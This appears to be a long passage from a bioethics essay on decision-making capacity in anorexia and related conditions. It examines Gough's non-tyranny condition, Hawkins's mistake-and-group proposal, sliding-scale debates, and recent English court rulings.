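Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A man may crave heroin and also wish that he didn't. On a common reading of Frankfurt, the craving is inauthentic because it conflicts with this higher-order desire, but it would be the man's own if he were content to have it.

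John Christman's test also considers how a person came to have a desire. The desire is authentic only if she would not be alienated from it after thinking hard, on many occasions, about how it arose. Being alienated from a desire means feeling and judging that it has no place in a life story she could accept. Her thinking must also be free of distorting factors, such as drugs, torture and intimidation. She doesn't have to actually do this thinking, because the test concerns how she would react if she did.

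Jonathan Pugh considers only a person's present attitudes. On his account, a person acts autonomously on a desire if she prefers to be moved by it and this preference coheres with her other preferences and with what she accepts as true. In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, Pugh (2020) warns that a theory of autonomy that is too demanding can deny people authority over decisions that others ought to respect, while one that isn't demanding enough can protect harmful decisions that have no claim to respect.

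Ms Reed, the cook who fell ill at 35, is a test case. Suppose her illness began with sore knees. After thinking it over, she decided to lose six kilograms. She lost them, felt proud and kept losing weight. At 36 she was dangerously thin and afraid of dying, and she wished she could stop wanting to lose weight. At 37 she is no longer torn. She says being thin matters more to her than cooking, her friends or staying alive, and she is glad to feel that way.

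The original diet passes all three tests. At 36 she fails Frankfurt's test, because she wishes she didn't have the desire, and Pugh's, because the desire clashes with her wish to live. She probably fails Christman's too, since she sees the desire as ruining her life. But at 37 she passes all three. She wants to have the desire, and it fits everything else she now prefers and believes. Her doctors have made her think about its history for months, and she still identifies with it. If she still had a faint wish to live, that wish would be the one that failed Pugh's test.

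### A desire that has changed all the others

Gough calls this the problem of tyrannical coherence. Ms Reed's desire had a harmless origin and now agrees with the rest of her mind, but only because other desires gave way whenever they clashed with it. If this is what happened, the agreement is a sign of how far she has lost control, but under the tests it wrongly counts as evidence that the desire is hers.

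Gough believes that a significant group of people with anorexia are in this position, and that similar cases occur in major depression and addiction, but does not estimate how many. The evidence comes mainly from clinical descriptions. In 2013 Charland, Hope, Stewart and Tan described anorexia as a "passion", a lasting and powerful state around which a person organizes her other feelings. Gough thinks the woman in Tan's interviews who did not mind dying had reached the last stage, in which someone who has to choose between losing weight and living gives up the wish to live. Hope and his colleagues later suggested that some patients produce such a preference only to justify themselves to a doctor. Those patients might still want to live. If so, their minds would be less coherent than they sound, and Pugh's test could detect the conflict.

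Defenders of the three tests, and of others like them, could resist the example by arguing, for instance, that no woman freely chooses to diet in a society that prizes thinness. Gough replies that this would make far too many desires inauthentic, because people pick up their religion, morals and even brand of toothpaste from society in much the same way.

Ms Reed's defenders could also say that she chose only to lose six kilograms, and that the wish to be thin no matter what is a second desire she never chose. Gough finds this ad hoc, because a desire can grow stronger without becoming a new one. Someone who wakes up wanting toast, finds no bread and goes out to buy some has had one desire all along. This is a somewhat weak comparison, since going to the shop doesn't require giving up anything important. But even if Ms Reed did acquire a second desire, her defenders would have to explain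 what was wrong with the way it grew out of the first, since many lifelong devotions begin as mild interests.

Christman could say that the desire itself distorts her reflection. But all his examples of distortion come from outside the person's mind, and he would need to explain why this desire distorts her reflection when a passion for music does not.

Pugh discussed a hypothetical patient much like Ms Reed and leaned towards accepting that her refusal should have legal weight. His alternative was to say that she gives thinness disproportionate importance because she has no reliable way of telling what is really valuable. Gough objects that this judges the content of her values and so abandons the search for a procedural account. It would also mean that nobody could autonomously put thinness first.

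Pugh takes a similar view of brainwashing. In an example he takes from Alfred Mele, professors have a promising philosophy student called Beth brainwashed into dropping her hobbies, so that her values become identical to those of her single-minded classmate Ann. Pugh thinks that the professors wrong Beth terribly but that she is autonomous afterwards. Gough sees an important difference between Beth and a patient like Ms Reed. The interference with Beth is over and her new values fit together as well as Ann's do, whereas one of Ms Reed's desires still overpowers the rest.

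Gough takes it as a working assumption that others should not have to respect a refusal like Ms Reed's. Pugh leans the other way, and the four-part ability to value that Harcarik and colleagues describe might also leave the decision with Ms Reed. The example will therefore persuade people who already feel sure that she can't decide, but to persuade anyone else, Gough has to explain what has gone wrong in her without relying on the fact that she chose to starve.

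### Non-tyranny

Gough's answer is a condition called non-tyranny, which says that a person has the capacity to make a decision only if she can resist the influence of any single affective state (a mood, emotion, urge or value) on it. She can resist a state by changing it or by keeping it from affecting what she does. Three features can take this ability away.

A state has fixity if it doesn't respond appropriately to the person's other states. A fixed state need not be permanent. The wish to die in depression, for example, often comes and goes, but apparently not because the person has found reasons for or against it.

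Direct motivational force is a pressure to act that is exhausting to resist. Some people with anorexia come to believe they should gain weight, and no longer want to lose it, but still find eating a constant struggle. Most desires lack this force. Gough, for example, wants to be healthy but feels no inner conflict when doing something unhealthy.

Inner influence is a desire's power to alter a person's other beliefs and desires. When Gough was giving up smoking, the craving came with arguments that one cigarette can't hurt, or that a shorter life with cigarettes would be better anyway. Gough found these arguments more disturbing than the craving because they seemed to be Gough's own thoughts.

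According to Gough, a state is tyrannical if it is fixed and also has either force or inner influence. Fixity alone is not enough, because a fixed desire may be easy to ignore. Nor is force or inner influence alone enough if the person could readily drop the state after thinking about it.

| Gough's example | Fixity | Direct motivational force | Inner influence | Able to resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
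| Committed vegan | No | No | No | Yes, but refuses to |
| Former smoker who still wants to smoke | Yes | No longer | No longer | Yes |
| Person who kicks a dog on impulse | No | Yes | None described | No, the urge came too fast |
| Advanced anorexia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The impulsive kick seems to be an exception because the urge is strong but not fixed. Gough explains that the person had no chance to reject the urge before acting. A depressed patient could likewise refuse urgent treatment during a sudden urge to die that would have passed. The three features are therefore only common ways of losing the ability to resist, and an assessor who checked only for them would miss such a patient.

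Non-tyranny departs from Frankfurt more sharply than the anorexia example suggests. In his 1971 paper, Frankfurt imagined an addict who is delighted with his addiction but would take the drug even if he wished he didn't want it. Frankfurt held that this man takes the drug of his own free will. Under non-tyranny, he lacks capacity to decide about the drug because he could not stop, whether or not he approved of his addiction.

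Whether a desire counts as fixed depends largely on what "appropriately" means in the definition of fixity. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood despite every argument and may have arranged the rest of her beliefs around her faith, which looks like fixity combined with inner influence. Gough would reply that people can devote their lives to one thing autonomously if their other attitudes support the devotion and it remains sensitive to those attitudes. But at 37 Ms Reed's other attitudes support her devotion too. To tell the two women apart, an assessor would have to find out whether anything could make either devotion give way, and decide what should make it do so. If mortal danger should, the Witness fails the test along with Ms Reed. If it need not, the assessor must find some other sign that Ms Reed's desire is unresponsive.

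### Cannot or will not

Gough responds to worries about unusual values by distinguishing between refusing to resist a value and being unable to. Gough, the vegan in the table, expects never to eat meat again but could decide to do so out of politeness or for health reasons. A conclusive argument that animals don't suffer would also change Gough's mind. Someone with a tyrannical desire could neither decide to act against it for such reasons nor give it up in response to an argument.

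A vegan who never eats meat and Ms Reed, who never eats enough, can look the same from the outside. Asking them may not help, because a patient who knows that she will lose the right to decide if she admits she can't eat has every reason to say that she could if she wanted to. The assessor also can't treat refusal as proof of inability, or everyone with anorexia who refused food would fail the assessment. Gough admits the danger of this circular reasoning but points out that assessors already reason this way, and that non-tyranny at least requires them to produce evidence that the patient is unable to resist.

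The best evidence that someone cannot resist a value would come from watching her try. At 36 Ms Reed wanted to stop losing weight and couldn't, which would help an assessor considerably. But she was also in conflict with herself then, so Frankfurt's and Pugh's tests would have detected the problem. Gough introduced non-tyranny for the later stage, when Ms Reed has stopped trying and the evidence is weakest. An assessor might reasonably rely on her failed attempts from a year earlier. For someone like Ms Dale, who may never have wanted to stop, there may be no such attempts.

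The philosopher Hanna Pickard doubts that people with such disorders are unable to resist. She writes mainly about addiction and personality disorder. People with addictions sometimes choose money over drugs, and many stop using drugs as they grow older and gain responsibilities and other sources of enjoyment. For some, coming to believe that they can change is enough to enable them to do so. Clinics hold patients accountable for their actions and encourage them to act differently, which would make little sense if patients had no control. Pickard concludes that people with these disorders have the willpower but use it only when sufficiently motivated, and she is sceptical when they say they can't resist.

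Gough accepts these facts but explains them differently. A new reason or belief may give a person an ability she didn't have before. Gough's father began smoking at 12 and spent many years wanting to stop, but managed it only when he had children. Gough believes the thought of endangering them gave him new willpower, rather than prompting him to use willpower he already had.

This is plausible for a change that takes years and transforms someone's life, but less so for small incentives. If a man turns down a drug whenever someone offers him money to do so, he apparently has the ability to refuse it. Saying that the money creates this ability each time, and that he loses it when the offer ends, comes close to saying that he lacks a good enough reason to refuse without the money. Neither philosopher offers an observation that would settle which of them is right, because an incentive that works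 could either reveal an ability or produce one.

The disagreement matters less for what a doctor should do first. If people can gain the ability to resist through encouragement, skills or something new to live for, as Gough thinks, a doctor should offer these before concluding that a patient can't decide. If they had the ability all along, the same help might lead them to use it. The two views lead to different conclusions when the help fails and the patient still refuses. Gough can then say that the patient lacks capacity, while on Pickard's view the patient probably still controls what she does. Some disability rights campaigners use an argument like Pickard's against capacity law as a whole.

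### The will to live

The will to live may be harder to resist than any addiction. Even suicidal people usually remain ambivalent about dying. The will to live is fixed and strongly motivating, and it probably shapes people's other beliefs, such as the belief that life is worth living. It can therefore be tyrannical by Gough's criteria, although hardly anyone thinks that wanting to stay alive makes a person unable to decide.

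Gough accepts this consequence. Gough thinks a man who betrays a friend under threat of death has not decided autonomously, because he could not resist his will to live. A man who is capable of giving his life for a cause but decides against it because he wants to live has decided autonomously, since he could have done otherwise. Gough also considers a cancer patient who has long believed, after careful thought, that the time has come to stop treatment, but who can't bring herself to refuse it when the moment arrives. On Gough's view her consent is not autonomous, even if treating her is the right thing to do.

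Love for one's children is another value that people endorse but cannot resist. A parent who sees a child in danger can't help rushing forward. Gough accepts that these actions are not autonomous and doesn't see this as a problem, because autonomy is only one ingredient of a good life. Gough also says that nobody should interfere with such actions, because they usually serve the person's own interests and values.

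That may be acceptable as a claim about autonomy, but judgments of capacity have practical consequences. The mother who gives a kidney to her son fails the non-tyranny condition if she could not possibly refuse him. Her surgeons could then not rely on her consent, and someone else would have to decide whether the operation was good for her. The same would apply to anyone who agrees to have a burst appendix removed because they are unable to face death. They would probably still get the operation, but they would count as lacking the capacity to consent to it. If many patients are like this, the non-tyranny condition violates the rule of inclusivity.

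Gough could limit the condition to states that make people act against their other values. The mother would then keep her capacity, because nothing else she cares about conflicts with the gift. But at 37 nothing else Ms Reed cares about conflicts with losing weight, so she would keep hers too, and the condition would no longer cover the patients it was designed for. Limiting the condition instead to states produced by a disorder would distinguish the mother from Ms Reed, but would bring back all the difficulties with pathological values.

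### How English law handles irresistible desires

An English judge who thinks a desire controls a patient's decision has to fit this into the Mental Capacity Act, usually by finding that the patient can't "use or weigh" information. Before the Act, Lord Donaldson held that a patient with capacity may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for no reason. In a later case that Pugh quotes, Mr Justice Jackson found that a woman with anorexia could not weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating because "the need not to gain weight overpowers all other thoughts."

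The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers describe a similar ruling about a woman called AB. Her hospital trust argued that her beliefs about cutting calories were "overvalued ideas" and mattered so much to her that she couldn't give other considerations their proper place. The court found that she lacked capacity and that these fixed beliefs were more than her subjective values. AB had once said that the illness made her feel safe, numbed her emotions and gave her a sense of achievement. Those are recognizable reasons for valuing something, so the ruling leaves open how to tell an overvalued idea from a very strongly held value.

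Paragraphs 4.21 and 4.22 of the Act's Code of Practice, which professionals must take into account, suggest that some people understand the relevant information but can't use it because another consideration is too strong for them to ignore. The Code's example is the compulsion not to eat in anorexia.

Pugh objects with the case of Sue, who has very mild headaches. Surgery might cure them but has a 90% chance of killing her. She can't ignore that risk, yet nobody would doubt her capacity to refuse the operation. Gough agrees that the Code picks out the wrong feature, since people who can't ignore something can still consider other things, change their minds or act against it. Gough also argues that the Code confuses people who don't use information with people who can't.

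The non-tyranny condition is meant to protect Sue, because Gough sees no reason to think that she couldn't choose the operation, even though she never would. This fits badly with what Gough says about the will to live. If Sue, like many people, could not bring herself to accept a 90% risk of death to relieve a mild headache, her refusal fails the condition too. Non-tyranny therefore shares a weakness with the Code, since under either one a person can count as incapable because a perfectly good reason leaves her no real alternative.

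Gough argues that, in practice, psychiatrists choose whichever reading of the Act supports the treatment they already favour. A narrow reading protects the refusal of anyone who can process the facts, including Ms Reed at 37, while a broad reading, with the Code, could disqualify almost anyone with an overwhelming reason. This complaint doesn't depend on the details of non-tyranny.

### Different disorders, different findings

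If Gough is right, patients with different diagnoses should get different results for reasons unrelated to their abilities. Sam Boyle argued in 2019 that this happens in anorexia. He found no recorded case in which a court had ruled that someone with anorexia had the capacity to refuse treatment for it, and no English court has since found a patient with longstanding anorexia capable of refusing nutrition. The people who reach court are unusually ill, so these cases don't show how doctors assess everyone else. At the Dutch clinic, psychiatrists found about two-thirds of the women capable.

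Judges and hospitals do distinguish between decisions when they assess capacity. In 39 Essex Chambers' *A Mental Health Trust v ER and An NHS Foundation Trust*, the health bodies agreed that ER, a severely underweight woman, could decide about her physical health but asked the court to declare that she could not decide about her anorexia. The judge spoke to her and thought her articulate and insightful about her condition. Whatever stopped her from deciding must have been specific to food and weight, much as non-tyranny would predict. The same pattern would appear if courts were reacting to the subject of the decision.

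Jillian Craigie and Ailsa Davies found that clinicians and judges sometimes treat the Act as a test of impaired control in cases of anorexia, but generally not in cases of alcohol dependence. A dependent drinker therefore tends to keep the right to make equally dangerous decisions. 39 Essex Chambers' *Table of Anorexia Cases* (2024) includes Ms X, who had both conditions and had been in hospital 45 times. The court found that she lacked capacity to decide about treatment for anorexia. But she had also made a valid advance decision to refuse treatment for liver disease, which required her to have capacity when she made it.

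Craigie and Davies attribute the difference to moral attitudes, because "anorexia develops in the pursuit of things that our society values". On this view, people see a woman who starves herself as the victim of too much self-discipline and a drinker as having too little. This is hard to prove from court judgments, and there is at least one other explanation. The Mental Health Act, which allows compulsory psychiatric treatment, excludes dependence on alcohol alone. Doctors can force-feed a detained patient with anorexia but have no comparable treatment to impose on a drinker, so they have less reason to question the drinker's capacity.

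Gough's third group is people with a diagnosis of emotionally unstable personality disorder, which involves intense and rapidly changing emotions. Many patients and survivors in Britain report that when they went to hospital for help with overwhelming suicidal urges, staff told them they had the capacity to decide whether to end their lives and so didn't need to be admitted. Nobody knows how often this happens. Gough argues that the finding of capacity is often wrong, because such patients perform well on cognitive tests but may be unable to resist a sudden and powerful urge.

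Even if these patients were correctly found to have capacity, that would not justify turning them away, just as it would not justify sending home a man with a broken leg. Capacity gives people the right to refuse treatment, and these patients were asking to be treated.

Capacity is more relevant when a suicidal person refuses help. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) discusses a proposal that doctors should override such refusals only if the patient lacks capacity, however high the risk seems. A clear rule is attractive, especially since doctors are poor at predicting suicide. But hopelessness, tunnel vision and extreme psychological pain may affect capacity, and the proposal relies on assessing the four abilities to detect these effects. Suicidal feelings can also change quickly, so a finding of capacity in the afternoon may no longer hold that evening. Gough's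 point about urges that leave no time for reflection applies here.

Feelings don't always lead a court to find incapacity. In 39 Essex Chambers' *Re Q*, a woman with bulimia refused treatment for dangerously low potassium. An independent psychiatrist thought she couldn't decide because of "pervasively low self-esteem and hopelessness." Her own doctors were less convinced that her sense of worthlessness was so pervasive, and in 2022 the judge found she had capacity. Neither the Act nor the Code explains how pervasive such a feeling must be to remove capacity. Non-tyranny would at least have given the experts a definite question to disagree about, which is whether Q could still act against the feeling.

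### The law in 2025 and 2026

The government has not updated the Code since publishing it in 2007. It consulted on a new draft in 2022 but did not take it forward. In October 2025 it announced another consultation, on rules for depriving people of their liberty in care, and said the responses would inform a final Code. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* describes the scope and timetable of that Code as unclear. The passage on considerations too strong to ignore therefore remains current, although professionals can depart from the Code where case law has overtaken it.

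Recent anorexia cases have mostly concerned what should happen to a patient after everyone agrees that she lacks capacity. Mental Health Law Online's *Case (Non-forcible treatment of anorexia)* reports a 2025 ruling about a detained patient, FF. The court accepted that she could not decide about treatment but ruled that feeding her by force was futile, highly burdensome and not in her best interests. In *Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust v CG*, a trust asked for a similar ruling about a 36-year-old woman but withdrew the request because her family, her doctors and an independent expert all opposed further coercion. Mills & Reeve's *Anorexia, capacity and treatment* (2026) lists the ten factors from this case for deciding when a trust should go to court, starting with whether anyone disputes that the patient lacks capacity.

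These rulings weaken one motive for Gough's argument. Finding a woman like Ms Reed capable seems unacceptable partly because of the thought that her doctors would then have to let her starve. But the court ruled out forced feeding for FF despite finding that FF lacked capacity. A finding of incapacity determines who makes the treatment decision, and that decision-maker may conclude that forcing treatment on the patient would do more harm than good.

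The dispute over a woman known as Patricia shows how much the outcomes can change. She is autistic and has had a diagnosis of anorexia since 2010. In 2023 a judge found that she had the capacity to conduct her court case but not to decide about treatment, and ruled that she should not be force-fed. By 2025 her body mass index was 7, although she said clearly that she did not want to die. A second judge lifted the ban because the autonomy it gave Patricia had placed "an impossible burden" on her.

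Patricia went back to court in 2026, aged 26, after her hospital stopped letting her eat by mouth and began feeding her entirely by tube, under restraint. She argued that she had the capacity to decide how she took in food. She was willing to eat and drink, and objected to what she saw as a false choice between forced feeding and no feeding. Mr Justice Peel (2026), in *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)*, found reason to believe that she lacked capacity to decide about feeding, but made no final ruling on her capacity.

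He dismissed her application because the Court of Protection, which decides cases under the Mental Capacity Act, has no power over psychiatric treatment that a detained patient receives under the Mental Health Act. Tube feeding for anorexia counts as psychiatric treatment, and the clinician in charge can impose it whether or not the patient has capacity. Patricia could still ask another court to review the treatment or bring a human rights claim. But proving that she could resist her desire to lose weight would not, by itself, have given her the right to refuse tube feeding.

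## Judging capacity by whether people can look after their own interests

Most of the proposals so far look for a fault in how a patient decides, such as a desire she cannot resist. Jennifer Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, also considers the decision's outcome. She thinks some refusals trouble us because the patient is about to do something terrible to herself and was more likely than most people to do it. Hawkins therefore redefines the capacity to make medical decisions as the ability to look after one's own interests at least as well as most people can.

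Buchanan and Brock treat capacity as the ability to make a good enough decision, where a good decision is coherent and suits the person's aims. Hawkins argues that these qualities are valuable because someone who can't put information together, or can't see which option serves their purpose, will probably not get what they want. In medicine, the goal is normally the patient's own welfare.

Hawkins uses the rule of inclusivity to decide how well people must be able to look after their own welfare. Under this rule, most adults must count as having capacity even though they sometimes choose badly, so the people who need protection are those who look after themselves less well than most.

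### Two conditions that count only together

Hawkins keeps the four abilities as requirements. A patient who has all four would lack capacity for a decision only if she met two further conditions. The mistake condition requires good evidence that she is making a serious prudential mistake, which means irrevocably choosing something much worse for herself than an easily available alternative. The group condition requires that she have a condition that research shows makes people more likely than usual to make such mistakes. Hawkins agrees that using either condition alone would be wrong. Doctors could use the mistake condition to overrule anyone who chose badly, and the group condition to take decisions away from people because of a diagnosis.

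An assessor needs some idea of what is good for a person to call a choice a mistake, and philosophers have no agreed theory of that. Hawkins relies on three things that nearly every theory gives some weight. She uses "happiness" to mean a generally positive emotional outlook on life rather than a passing pleasure. Evaluative engagement means taking part in the relationships and projects that matter most to a person. The third is suffering, physical or mental, which makes a life go worse. These measures are too rough to show that one drug would suit a patient slightly better than another, but they might show that a woman is choosing death when the life ahead of her would contain far more good than bad.

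The assessor has to apply all three from the patient's point of view. A surgeon who thinks life is always worth prolonging, or that disability is always dreadful, must set those opinions aside. Hawkins wants assessors to predict how the patient herself will see the decision as she lives with its results, rather than rely only on what she wants today. People often pursue something that later makes them miserable or deprives them of something they care about more, and then say they chose badly.

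Hawkins accepts that her proposal breaks the rule of value neutrality as usually stated, but argues that it still serves the rule's purposes. Those are to stop doctors imposing ideals that do a patient no good and to leave people free to make ordinary mistakes. As a safeguard, several people would take part in each assessment, led by a specially trained psychiatric consultant, and would have to justify their views to one another. If they couldn't agree that the patient was making a serious mistake, the patient would keep the right to decide. Hawkins wants researchers to develop the idea before any hospital adopts it.

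Patients sometimes deliberately sacrifice their own good. A severely depressed man might turn down an expensive treatment so that his daughter can finish university. Hawkins says that welfare is only the default aim of medical decisions, and that anyone able to look after his own interests may set them aside. Hawkins would deny this freedom to someone without that ability, because for him it is "not really meaningful". But the father may know exactly what he is giving up, and he might have done the same before he became ill. Under the two conditions, he could lose the right to make a sacrifice that a healthy man could make for the same reasons. Assessors could avoid this by not counting deliberate sacrifices as mistakes, but they would then have to find out whether his daughter was his real reason.

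### Terence, Donna and a patient who may refuse

Hawkins tests the conditions on two invented patients. Terence, loosely based on the women in Tan's interviews, was diagnosed with anorexia two years ago. He was stable for a while but is now dangerously thin. He knows that he is ill and may die, and says he would rather die than put on weight. Because he has the four abilities, his doctors accept his refusal of treatment, and he dies at home several weeks later.

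With treatment, Terence still had a good chance of recovering fully. Hawkins concludes that he gave up many years that he himself would have found good, so he meets the mistake condition. To establish the group condition, researchers would have to follow patients over time and show that those who recover fully tend to have good lives. Showing that people with anorexia often make choices that kill them is not enough, since choosing death is not always a mistake. If patients who recover fully do tend to have good lives, refusing treatment while recovery is still likely is a serious mistake, and people with anorexia are especially prone to it.

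Hawkins adapted the case of Donna from Halpern's Ms G. Donna is an artist in her fifties with diabetes. She adjusted well to losing one leg and seems calm about an operation to remove the other. Straight after the operation, she refuses all treatment, including antibiotics to prevent infection, and accepts only comfort care. A psychiatrist discovers that her husband came to the hospital to tell her he was leaving her for someone else. Donna passes the standard assessment, develops an infection and dies.

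Halpern would say that despair had closed Donna's mind to evidence about her future. Hawkins finds this plausible, but Hawkins's own mistake condition depends on what Donna's future would probably have been like. Donna had close friends and work that her disability didn't affect. She had recovered from depression before, and most people eventually get over the end of a marriage.

It is harder to show that Donna meets the group condition. The psychiatrists Hawkins consulted disagreed about whether she had any diagnosis, and her symptoms were too recent to count as clinical depression. Hawkins suggests that some people who have just had life-changing news are unable to think or care about their likely future, and that they could count as a group without a diagnosis. Researchers would still have to find out how often such people make serious mistakes. If groups like this cause problems, Hawkins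 would limit the condition to clear diagnoses. Donna might then keep her right to refuse, in which case the proposal would fail in one of the two cases it was meant to solve.

If Terence had instead been ill for 20 years and treatment had repeatedly failed, Hawkins would probably leave him free to refuse it. Many people with severe and enduring anorexia have very little chance of full recovery, and a significant number report a poor quality of life. She claims only that refusing treatment would not clearly be bad for such a patient, not that it would be good. She calls all her verdicts on particular cases guesses, because real verdicts would need much better evidence.

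Ms Dale, who has been ill for 16 years, might therefore keep the right to decide, while Ms Reed, ill for two, might lose it. Kim's earlier test separated them in the same way. Hawkins has a better reason for doing so, since their prospects really may differ, but the two women's states of mind are the same. If an effective treatment for long-standing anorexia became available, Ms Dale could lose capacity that day without having changed.

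Hawkins could answer that Ms Dale had always been bad at looking after her interests, but that this did no harm while she had no better option. If so, the assessors who said that she had capacity were only saying that there was no good reason to overrule her, and were not describing an ability of hers.

### Why the group condition matters

Assessors will sometimes see a mistake where there isn't one, and how often the mistakes they report are real depends on whom they assess. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessor detects 80% of serious prudential mistakes and raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases. She sees 1,000 people from a group in which 5% are making such a mistake and 1,000 from a group in which 40% are.

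| | 5% are making a serious mistake | 40% are making a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| People making a mistake | 50 | 400 |
| Mistakes she detects | 40 | 320 |
| False alarms | 95 | 60 |
| All her findings of a mistake | 135 | 380 |
| Share of those findings that are right | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% | 320 ÷ 380 = 84% |

Although the assessor is equally skilled in both groups, most of the people she would overrule in the first group are not making a serious mistake, whereas most of those in the second are.

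Hawkins's wording also seems too loose, given these figures. If ordinary people err 5% of the time, a group that errs 6% of the time is more likely than usual to make mistakes, but only about a third of the assessor's findings about that group would be right. More than 11% of the group would have to be making a serious mistake for most of her findings to be right.

Hawkins defends the group condition differently. She needs it to distinguish people who can't look after their interests from people who chose badly on this occasion. The same numbers help with this. If 5 people in 100 would make a serious mistake anyway, and 40 in 100 in the high-risk group do, about 35 of those 40 mistakes are presumably due to whatever puts the group at high risk. Most of the mistakes would then reflect an inability, although nobody could say which ones.

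But the table also shows that the assessor's false suspicions harm people only in the second group. In both groups, the assessor wrongly suspects one in ten of the people who are not making a mistake. The group condition lets everyone in the first group keep their decisions, but 60 people in the second wrongly lose theirs. Two women could refuse the same operation for equally good reasons, and the assessor could misjudge both in the same way, but doctors would overrule only the one with the relevant diagnosis, partly because of how other people with that diagnosis behave.

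Hawkins can fairly reply that the diagnosis alone is never enough, and that the woman would still be free to make other decisions. Assessors could also reduce the harm by reporting a mistake only when nearly certain. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 2%, 12 people would wrongly lose the right to make the decision instead of 60, though assessors would miss more real mistakes.

The true figures would be difficult to find. Researchers must decide which refusals were mistakes before they can count them, and they can't ask patients who died. If researchers share assessors' prejudices about a group, they will overestimate how often its members make mistakes, and their estimate will seem to justify the assessors' findings.

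### When the harm counts by itself

In *Harmful Choices, the Case of C, and Decision-Making Competence*, Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young (2022) argue that an assessor should sometimes find a person incapable of making a decision because the decision is so harmful to her. They do not require a group condition. Their main example is a 2015 English case about a woman known as C.

C was about 50 when she took an overdose that damaged her liver and kidneys. She needed dialysis three times a week and would probably die within ten days without it. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, the judge, MacDonald (2015), records that a specialist put the chance of her kidneys recovering at 85 to 95%. That chance was shrinking with time and would fall below 20% if they had not recovered within three months. C refused further dialysis. She feared lifelong illness and treatment. She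 also feared growing old and poor, because she had always valued youth, beauty and money.

The hospital accepted that C understood the facts but argued that she couldn't use or weigh her good prognosis, and two psychiatrists agreed that she lacked capacity. The judge, MacDonald, disagreed. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), he found that C accepted the prognosis but that other things mattered more to her. A person who can weigh a fact may still give it no weight. MacDonald treated the outcome of C's decision as irrelevant to her capacity and quoted an earlier judge's warning against allowing "the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity". C died before he published his reasons. Mental Capacity Law and Policy now calls his summary of the law "then-authoritative", but the rule that an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity is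 in the Mental Capacity Act.

Pickering and colleagues call the judge's view internalism because it makes capacity depend only on what happens in a person's mind. They think this misrepresents how decisions work, and that assessors cannot reach some findings of incapacity without considering the outcome. They are partly right, since the hospital would hardly have gone to court if C had given her prognosis just as little weight but agreed to dialysis. *The values and rules of capacity assessments* goes further and argues that assessors cannot avoid judging a patient's values, so they should use a model that is openly biased against serious prudential mistakes.

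Hawkins objects that if harm can count by itself, too many people will lose their freedom to choose badly. In the illustration, an assessor who applied only the mistake condition to ordinary patients would be wrong about 70% of those she overruled. What counts as harm is also unsettled after fifty years of debate, as Fox points out in a commentary on Pickering and colleagues. If death harms C only when the life she would otherwise have had was worth living, an assessor must decide whether to judge that life by C's values in 2015 or by those she might have developed later.

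Hawkins's conditions might well have left the decision with C. In the previous year she had been treated for cancer and had lost her partner, business and home. People often recover from such losses, but the specialist's confidence about her kidneys did not show that she would come to value the years ahead. The evidence about her mental disorder was also far from conclusive, so placing her in a group would have been difficult.

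### Demanding more ability when more is at stake

A more common way to take harm into account is the sliding scale, which requires more ability for riskier decisions. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that argue for or against it. Of these, 22 supported the sliding scale, 12 held that the required level of ability should stay the same but that assessors need stronger evidence of capacity when the stakes are high, and 7 endorsed neither view.

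Many clinicians already use a sliding scale. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists in general hospitals, describes a woman with anorexia who also had trouble swallowing. One assessor found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a therapist concluded that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the team had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Defenders of the scale would say she had always had enough ability for a fairly safe decision, but to critics it looks as if she gained an ability because someone else's estimate of the risk changed.

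Berens and Kim found that the objection authors discuss most is that the sliding scale makes capacity asymmetrical. If refusing an operation is much riskier than having it, a patient might have the capacity to consent but not to refuse, even though she is considering the same facts in both cases. Some defenders accept this as odd but tolerable. Others say that consenting and refusing are separate decisions, which people reach by different reasoning. Still others say that a risky refusal only gives doctors a reason to check the patient's capacity, and that their finding applies to her consent as well.

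Hawkins's proposal is lopsided in the same way. Terence meets the mistake condition only while he refuses treatment. If he agreed, he would no longer be making a serious mistake and would count as having capacity, even if nothing else about him had changed. Hawkins could also say that consent and refusal are separate decisions, but Terence could still keep control only by agreeing with his doctors.

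A later paper, *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Kim and Berens, 2023), defends the sliding scale as coherent and not paternalistic. Part of their case compares how often fixed and sliding thresholds lead to errors. They imagine scores from 0 to 100, with a middle zone where assessors can't be sure who has capacity. Suppose a fixed threshold is 50, and a sliding one is 35 for choosing between similar antibiotics and 65 for refusing life-saving treatment. A man who scores 45 could choose his own antibiotic under the sliding threshold but not the fixed one. Because low-risk decisions are much more common than high-risk ones, Kim and Berens conclude that a fixed threshold would wrongly take decisions away from capable people more often.

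This is a good argument for leniency in everyday decisions. But Kim and Berens show that in high-risk decisions, the sliding scale more often classifies capable people as incapable. Those patients may lose control over whether they live or die, which matters far more than a choice of antibiotic, so fewer errors overall doesn't settle the question. Counting errors also assumes that people have or lack capacity before anyone chooses a threshold. A critic could accept the whole argument and still say that risk affects only how much evidence an assessor needs.

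The dispute over the sliding scale is partly about what capacity means. Of the publications Berens and Kim classified, all nine that treat capacity purely as a matter of a person's internal abilities rejected the scale, while 16 of the 17 that allow outside factors to count accepted it. The dispute may not matter for Hawkins's two patients, Terence and Donna. They understand and reason well enough to pass a strict test of the four abilities, so raising the threshold would probably not change the result.

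### The true self and Dax Cowart

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published Hawkins's article in August 2024 with more than a dozen commentaries. *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity* (Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) suggests that her cases trouble people because the patients are not acting as their true selves, meaning who they are deep down. The paper offers this as a friendly interpretation and acknowledges that a prudential mistake may be something different.

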